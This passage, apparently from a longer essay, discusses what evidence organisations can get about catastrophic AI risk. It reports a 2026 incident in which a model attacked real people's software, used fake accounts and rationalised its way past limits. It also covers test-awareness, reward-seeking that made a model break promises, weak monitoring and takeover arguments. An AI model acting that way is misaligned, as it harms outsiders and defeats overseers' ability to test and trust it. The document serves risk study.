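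## What evidence about catastrophic AI risk do organisations get?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody has seen the payoff that optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree about. Organisations have to rely on indirect evidence. They can test a system in situations they set up, investigate incidents in which a system does something harmful or forbidden that nobody planned, and study how bad behaviour arises by changing a system's training or beliefs and measuring the effect. These methods produce far more data than waiting for a disaster. But the data help to settle the disagreement only if optimists and pessimists would expect different results and findings about today's systems still hold for the more capable ones that could do the worst damage.

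### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what frontier systems can do. In July 2026 it gave several AI models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of the ten involved Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

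In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target might later install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

This failure is strong evidence against the belief that current systems reliably respect the limits of a task, because anyone who held that belief should have found it very surprising. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both have expected a failure of this size in 2026, in which case the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1.

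Incidents also differ from the payoffs in a bandit model because somebody has to find them. Zollman's simulated researchers learn their number of wins and losses without searching. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, the company found a fourth case, dating from January, among transcripts the search had missed. Until then, that case had counted as a good result. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

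### Replaying the attack

One incident cannot show how often a model would do the same thing again, or why. AISI tried to find out by replaying the incident, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm and whether the exercise allowed it.

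After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. After all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models often attacked under conditions where they answered, when asked, that a real person would suffer. Only Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack.

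Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but its reasons were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the information about training to confirm it. Such reasoning also makes incidents harder to find. In one of Anthropic's own cases, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

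The replays show how much a result can depend on the method used to get it. If researchers had only asked Mythos 5 questions, it would have looked fairly safe, at least when it had a few facts about the maintainer.

AISI also ran a broader test of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, running each one two to five times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

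| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
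| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

In a bandit model, an agent cannot distinguish two arms with the same record. Here, two AI models scored 0 per cent for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models like GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. The replays, which start with an attack already under way, fit this inference, because GPT-5.5 often continued the attack. However, the replays also counted preparations for an attack, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 0 per cent scores.

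An AI system's behaviour depends on the situation, so it has no single success rate that researchers could estimate by running it often enough. Researchers have to guess which situations will matter.

### Awareness of being tested

The evidence also depends on what the system takes the situation to be. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected a test much more often. They may behave better, or they may be better at noticing tests, and AISI says it cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's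 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

An invented example shows how much evidence is lost when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model is either safe and never attacks, or unsafe and attacks in 30 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. Researchers run ten tests and see no attack. A safe model always gives this result. An unsafe model that recognises a share *q* of tests gets through one test without attacking with probability 1 − 0.3(1 − *q*), and through all ten with probability (1 − 0.3(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

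| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that an unsafe model passes all ten | Likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" | Confidence in "safe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 35 | 97% |
| 50% | 20% | 5 | 84% |
| 90% | 74% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the bottom row, a million tests would provide no more evidence than one. This is worse than with rare disasters, where learning is slow but enough trials would eventually settle the question. Even at 90 per cent, extra tests help only if the model recognises each one independently of the others. If it has learned to recognise one laboratory's style, it will recognise nearly all of that laboratory's tests.

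A model that recognises every test may still be safe and behave just as well when it isn't being tested, but its good test results can't prove this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. This result is less reassuring the more often the models knew what the researchers were looking for.

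Bad test results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones. In the example, a single attack would prove the model unsafe. Real cases are less clear, since a model may misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise researchers to take such behaviour seriously. Mythos 5 had also called its victims simulated when they were real. OpenAI has found that, during ordinary internal work, its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the traffic it examined.

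If pessimists are right that current systems misbehave, tests can provide fairly clear evidence of it. Optimists have more trouble showing that they are right, because a capable model that behaves well could always have done so because it noticed the test. Better test design might reduce this difference, but so far the newer models in AISI's study have noticed tests more often.

### METR's review

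Companies combine many results of this sort into an overall judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assesses the risk from misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It bases the last claim partly on tests and partly on its experience with earlier models. It acknowledges that behaviour might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

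METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier systems, reviewed the argument in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

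METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had claimed. It thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

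If a method would probably yield the verdict "low" whether the risk was low or high, the verdict is weak evidence that the risk is low. METR could still agree that the risk was low, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its aims. That is good evidence about the models of July 2026, but it will stop applying as systems improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used a similar argument. Opus 4's limited capabilities, together with experience of earlier models, helped to justify its view that hidden misaligned reasoning was unlikely.

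This source of reassurance already looks weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the review, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

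Other organisations may not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much greater access but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid giving rival developers information that could speed them up. Zollman's simulated researchers see their neighbours' results in full, even if they have few neighbours, whereas outsiders have to trust METR's summary of what it saw. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not have brought optimists and pessimists into agreement.

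### Measuring why a model behaves well

Research on how bad behaviour arises can avoid some of these problems. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so good behaviour is no evidence about which kind the developers have made.

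The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed.

1. They took two copies of a model and wrote thousands of artificial documents for each, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
2. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who want the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
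3. They trained each copy on its documents, so that it absorbed the claims as background knowledge. A claim in the instructions might have looked like a test.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did. If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference from one copy to the other, the model is reward-seeking.

The documents had to name both parties. In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the results did not show whose preferences the models were trying to satisfy.

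Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete the work only by breaking the promise.

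| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot plausibly explain the growth in the difference. The same pattern appeared in a task about falsifying records and in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. In the style tasks, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, while the results for conflicts between users, developers and a fictional law changed much less.

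The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted, as the gap between its 9 per cent and the 87 per cent in the neighbouring column shows. An ordinary honesty test might have recorded the 9 per cent as a good result. A test loses information when a model behaves well to please the examiner, and the researchers recovered some of it by comparing the model's behaviour under two beliefs about what the grader wanted.

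This is close to a bandit problem, because the researchers can repeat the trials and count the outcomes. But the experiment is fairly narrow, covering one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that the method might find no reward-seeking in a new model only because the documents did not work properly. They are also unsure whether the method will work on future models, which might recognise the beliefs as implanted.

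### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

Zollman's model assumes fixed success rates, but frontier systems change every few months. Evidence about one system is useful for the next only to the extent that the two resemble each other.

AISI's broad test shows how badly an estimate from one model can fail for its successors. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs. If the runs were independent and its successors shared the same fixed rate, a rate above 0.6 per cent would have been very unlikely. But the rate was 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the rise in September. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose with Mythos 5 and then fell.

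GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but its reasoning showed that it mostly held back because of practical obstacles, and more capable models can overcome more obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might partly explain why attacks became more frequent. A researcher might have predicted the rise from this reasoning, but not from the attack rate alone. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra less well, which mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise when they held back.

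Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that no amount of such evidence will be enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the period before systems become able to overpower humanity and the period after. Engineers can experiment and correct mistakes only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

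A more capable system will differ in many ways from the ones engineers have tested, and some of the differences will matter in ways that nobody foresaw. One certain difference is that the more capable system could gain from trying to take control. A weak system that wanted control would gain nothing by trying, so its obedience is compatible with almost any aim. As with tests that a system recognises, more realism doesn't solve the problem, because researchers cannot safely give a system a real opportunity to take over. A mature theory of how these systems work might let engineers predict what a more capable one will do, as physics does for the probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is nowhere near one. If the first attempt with a system that could take over fails, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

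Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand. He wrote this before the book, in response to the same argument. He argues that researchers can produce small versions of the feared failures, try out remedies and find out which work, as in other fields of engineering. He concedes that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build more powerful systems, and that it is not clear from experience which small failures are the right analogies for the large one. He therefore thinks the institutional problem is much harder than it would otherwise be, but that the scientific problem is not so different from others.

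AI companies rely on a more confident version of this reply. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes highly capable AI as one point in a continuous series of systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Anthropic assumes something similar when it uses its experience with earlier models in the risk report, although it admits that sudden change could undermine this approach.

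The disagreement is about how strongly one system's behaviour predicts another's, and further tests of today's systems may not resolve it. Suppose two people are certain that the current system is safe. Each thinks the next system will resemble it with probability *c*, and gives the next system a 50 per cent chance of being safe if it doesn't. Their confidence that the next system is safe is then *c* + 0.5(1 − *c*). Someone with a *c* of 0.9 is 95 per cent confident, and someone with a *c* of 0.2 is 60 per cent confident. More tests of the current system cannot narrow the gap between them, because both are already certain that it is safe.

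Organisations could learn about *c* from past changes of generation. But each change counts as roughly one observation, even if researchers carry out thousands of runs before and after it. Researchers have carefully studied only a few changes, and Yudkowsky and Soares would object that all of them happened before the one that matters.

Some observations would still favour one side. Christiano's view would gain support if researchers studying weaker systems correctly predicted, several times in a row, how stronger ones would fail. It would gain more if remedies developed on weaker systems kept working on stronger ones, including in situations the stronger ones took to be real. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if serious failures appeared with no earlier sign, if remedies stopped working from one generation to the next, or if good behaviour disappeared once a system believed nobody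 could correct it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Optimists often make two claims together, and the evidence supports the first better than the second. The first is that researchers can discover and study kinds of failure in weaker systems. Højmark and colleagues did this for reward-seeking and could follow its growth through training, which would have been hard if it had appeared without warning in a finished model. This supports Christiano. The second claim is that a system's good record is a reason to trust its successor. GPT-5.5's zero is evidence against this, as is the o3 experiment, in which honesty depended on the grader. The drop in attacks among Anthropic's newer models would be good evidence that developers can correct a failure once they have seen it, if researchers could rule out that the models were recognising the test.

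### Which questions have feedback

The questions in the dispute over AI risk differ a great deal in how much organisations can learn about them.

| Question | What organisations can observe | Resemblance to a bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method make a given model more reward-seeking? | Hundreds of repeatable trials | Close |
| Does a given model attack outsiders in a simulated exercise? | Hundreds of runs | Close for failures, weaker for good results if the model recognises the test |
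| How often do systems misbehave in real use? | Incidents that somebody looks for and finds | Partial, because unnoticed failures count as successes |
| Will a remedy that works on this system work on the next? | About one observation per generation | Slight |
| Would a system that could overpower people choose to do so? | Nothing direct beforehand | Almost none |

Zollman's reasons for diversity apply well to the first two rows. A research group that backs the wrong method on these questions will find out, and so will its rivals if the results are public. For the last row, people can only infer an answer from the rows above it, and how much they trust that inference depends on their *c*. Separate organisations could gather excellent evidence on the first two questions for years, agree about all of it, and still disagree about the last question as much as they did at the start.

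## What changes when one trial can end all the others?

In Zollman's models, a community can resolve its doubts about an arm by trying it, because a bad result does little harm and everyone is still there to learn from it. If a trial can cause a catastrophe, a bad result may do great harm, and some or all of the community may not survive to learn from it.

### Why exploration is usually cheap

An agent's regret in a bandit problem is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best arm. People who design learning algorithms usually want the average regret per round to shrink towards zero, which can happen even if the agent makes many mistakes. An agent that loses one unit in each of its first 1,000 rounds and then chooses perfectly has an average regret of 0.1 units after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 units after a million. Because each early loss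 has an upper limit, enough good rounds will make its effect on the average negligible.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable. A standard algorithm in effect tries everything and keeps what works, which would be unsafe for a surgical robot. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving all the rounds.

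Suppose an agent has 1,000 rounds. It spends the first 20 on methods that each carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, then finds a risk-free method and uses it for the other 980. Its payoffs sum to 20 × 0.95 + 980 = 999 out of a possible 1,000, which looks like an excellent record. But their product is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the agent had a 64 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The average risk per round was only 0.1 per cent, but the average is a poor guide to the chance of survival. When the individual risks are small, that chance is close to e⁻ᴿ, where *R* is the sum of the risks taken over all rounds. Here *R* is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Another million safe rounds would lower the average but leave *R* at 1. An agent can make up for a limited loss by doing well later, but it cannot offset a risk of catastrophe this way.

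### Ten organisations

Suppose ten organisations each run one trial of a powerful new system. Their designs differ, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw that the trial would trigger. The chance that all ten trials go well is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is about 18 per cent.

The danger might instead lie in something that all ten designs share, such as the way the organisations train their systems. If there is a 2 per cent chance that this shared technology is fatal at first use, the first trial either causes the catastrophe or shows that the technology is safe. The other nine trials add no risk, but nobody learns anything from them. The middle row of the table gives an intermediate case, in which a dangerous technology can get through several trials before it does harm.

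| Source of the danger | Risk from one trial | Risk from ten trials | What people know if all ten go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each design has its own 2% chance of a fatal flaw | 2% | 18% | All ten designs are safe |
| The shared technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case each trial has a 10% chance of catastrophe | 2% | 13% | The chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 8% |
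| The shared technology has a 2% chance of being fatal at first use | 2% | 2% | The technology is safe, as they knew after one trial |

Variety protects Zollman's community, but here it increases the total risk, because ten different designs create ten separate chances of disaster, while copies of one design work or fail together. Testing all ten yields more information, but the community may not need it. If the first design works and the other nine organisations adopt it, the total risk is 2 per cent instead of 18. Testing the other designs is worthwhile only if one of them might be much better.

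Fast communication therefore has an advantage that it lacks in Zollman's simulations, because organisations that hear of a success can skip their own dangerous trial. This advantage is smaller in the middle row, where one good result proves little.

A failed trial is also less useful than in a bandit model, because there may be no survivors to learn from it, or any survivors may be unable to act on what they learn.

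### Asking for help

If trial and error is too dangerous, an agent needs some other way to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell let it ask a mentor.

1. In each round the agent faces a situation. It either acts or asks the mentor.
2. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation, and the agent gets the payoff of that action.
3. The agent never sees any payoffs, whether it asks or not.
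4. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus its own.

The third point follows from what the payoffs represent. People can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody does not find out whether the chance of a crash was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Near misses sometimes hint at the probability but rarely reveal it.

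The agent also has to apply what it learns in one situation to others, since it may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works better the more alike the situations are. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, its chance of surviving that round falls by at most a fixed number *L* times the distance between the two situations. AI optimists who trust a good record on weaker systems are making a similar assumption.

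Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can have regret that approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. In this worst case, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into sections, each with its own right action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. They use more sections than the agent asks questions, but fewer than there are rounds, so in most sections the agent can only guess. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, an *L* of 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 times, there are at least 9,000 sections in which it never asks. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but *R* comes to about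 11, and the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

This result covers the worst case, and the dangers of a real technology may follow a pattern that is easier to learn. Still, it shows that careful behaviour in each round is not enough if the agent keeps taking small risks in situations it does not understand.

Plaut and colleagues also show when a mentor makes learning safe. The mentor's behavior must belong to a family of rules that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Lessons must also transfer between similar situations, as before. The agent can then follow a standard learning method, asking the mentor occasionally at random and whenever its situation is too different from every one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of rounds grows, both the agent's regret and the share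 of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

This can take a long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions the agent asks in *T* rounds grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in a million rounds when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10, so in a complicated environment the agent would need help most of the time.

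*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward while their actions permanently change their surroundings. It illustrates the need for outside help with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own cannot tell which is which, however clever it is.

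*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers the case where no mentor is available and the agent can only act or abstain. Acting earns at most 1 unit in a round but can lose any amount. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have done. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut prove that if it acts in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, its expected regret can be infinite. They also give a cautious algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around what is familiar and stops acting wherever the results show harm. When situations come from a fixed source, the algorithm's average regret goes to zero. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot explore safely and does best to abstain every time.

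It is hard to say who the mentor could be for frontier AI. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's examples include a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. These people have done the job themselves, but nobody has experience of releasing a system that could overpower humanity. Outside evaluators such as METR can point out problems, but METR's reassurance about Anthropic's July models rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities. An older AI system could check a newer one, though it might miss the very dangers that come from the newer system's greater ability. The mature theory that Yudkowsky and Soares find missing might also take a mentor's place.

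Optimists and pessimists would probably also choose different mentors. The theorem guarantees only that an agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor who always recommends waiting would protect people from a new system's dangers but teach them nothing about how to build a safe one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that when there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

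### Breakdowns that people survive

Many technologies fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, mention aircraft makers who wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After the new batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

In Keller and Rady's model, several users choose between a safe machine with a known cost and a risky machine that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. The risky machine breaks down at random, more often if it is bad, and users see each other's breakdowns. They learn about the risky machine only when someone runs it, because an idle machine cannot break down.

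In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down, so every period without a breakdown makes the users more optimistic. Suppose they start with a 50 per cent chance that the machine is bad, and that a bad one breaks down once every ten years on average. After one user runs it for ten years without a breakdown, that chance falls to 27 per cent. Ten users running ten machines reach the same figure after one year without a breakdown. If any machine breaks down, the chance jumps to 100 per cent and all the users switch to the safe machine for good.

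People are much more willing to experiment if they can switch. Suppose the safe machine costs 1 unit a year, each breakdown of the risky machine costs 20 units, and users discount future costs at 5 per cent a year. If the risky machine is bad, it costs 2 units a year on average, so users who could never switch would choose it only if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of being bad. If they can switch after a breakdown, that limit rises to 75 per cent for a single user and 95 per cent for ten who cooperate. The limit is higher for ten because they find out sooner whether the machine is bad and share the cost of doing so. Keller and Rady show that even users who care only about their own costs will accept a higher chance of a bad machine when others are experimenting too.

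This changes if the first breakdown is permanent. Suppose every user then loses 100 units a year forever, and switching no longer helps. The last row of the table compares using the risky machine from the start with never using it.

| After the first breakdown | Highest chance of a bad machine that one user accepts | The same for ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch to the safe machine | 75% | 95% |
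| Users have to continue with the risky machine | 50% | 50% |
| Every user bears a cost of 100 units a year for ever | 1.5% | 1% |

The size of the loss causes most of the drop in the last row, but the effect of having more users also reverses. Ten users should be bolder than one when they can act on what they discover, and slightly more cautious when they cannot. In the last row, nine more machines make the breakdown happen sooner, and discovering it early helps nobody.

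Each year without a breakdown still makes users more confident in the machine, even when the first breakdown is final. If the machine is bad, their confidence keeps growing until it fails, and by then it is too late to act on the evidence that they were wrong.

### Does information come from waiting or from use?

In Keller and Rady's model, people who wait learn nothing. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree about whether this is true of AI, and that disagreement explains much of the difference in their advice.

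Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting transformative technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Waiting provides information because the harm, if it exists, comes to light at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption partly as a simplification and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in use everywhere.

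Since waiting reveals more about the risk and adoption may be permanent, it is best to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. In one example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if one is coming, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology makes output grow by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if output grows by 3.8 per cent.

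In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's capability. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years of delay take away a smaller share of the total benefit. Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that these conclusions depend on where information about harms comes from. In its main model, which has two periods, the information comes from use. The more people use the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second.

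Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 unit per period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage of 4. A planner gives harm a 26 per cent chance and values the second of two periods at 90 per cent of the first. If she could learn nothing from using the technology, full use would have an expected value of 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04 units per period, so she would not use it. But she would learn from one period of full use whether it is harmful. If she can then withdraw it, she expects to lose 0.04 units in the first period and has a 74 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit in the second, which makes full use worth about 0.63 units overall. If she cannot withdraw it, full use is worth about −0.08 units, but starting at half scale is worth about 0.12. At half scale she has an even chance of noticing any harm before she moves to full use, and if she notices it, she is stuck with only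 half the damage.

Gans compares planners who can learn with planners who cannot. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Source of information | If people can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and some pessimists adopt sooner |
| Laboratory work that takes time but needs no adoption | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

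Gans makes a good case for early use when people can notice and limit the harm, as with misinformation or disruption to jobs. The case is much weaker for catastrophe. In Gans's model, half the use does half the damage, but a system that could take control might do as much harm running on one company's servers as it would in a million offices. There might also be no clear sign of harm before the catastrophe.

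Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption does not fit a catastrophe caused by use either. If nobody builds a dangerous system, ten years without a disaster provide no evidence about what it would have done. Waiting then has value only if people use the time to learn more, for example by studying weaker systems, or to make the technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or speed up learning, and leave both possibilities to future work.

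In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, since some side effects may become visible only after enough use and enough time. In their model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and the regulator does not know exactly what the firm learns or wants. The best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. Delay can also allow time for new laws and safety research that make a dangerous technology less dangerous. However, harm in this model rises smoothly with scale, and a speed limit would give less protection against a system that is harmless up to some unknown level and then suddenly able to take over.

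*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) covers a single firm's decision about investing in AI. A firm that waits can see how AI develops before it spends money, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business. It can learn this from a small pilot and still be free to abandon the project. A pilot is sensible for a firm that risks only its own investment, but the developer of a frontier system would first have to know that a small trial could cause only small harm.

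Gans also gives a reason for diversity of research, though not of action, that does not require anyone to take a dangerous risk. If a widely used kind of AI turns out to be harmful, regulators will need an alternative, and by then it may be too late to develop one. Gans points to nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons pushed the industry towards particular reactor designs and away from ones that might have been safer. Public funding could keep several kinds of AI under development even if one dominates in use.

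### Successive generations

A risky technology may harm people who don't benefit from it. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models a sequence of generations that each live for two periods. The young decide whether to use the technology, and they get all the benefit, but a disaster harms both young and old. People learn about the technology only by using it, and each period of use without a disaster makes the next generation more confident.

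When the damage lasts for only one period, the young have two opposing motives. If they expect the next generation to take the risk anyway, they might as well have the benefit themselves. But they may worry that a successful trial will encourage the next generation to take risks that today's young will suffer from in old age. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so a society may experiment too much or too little.

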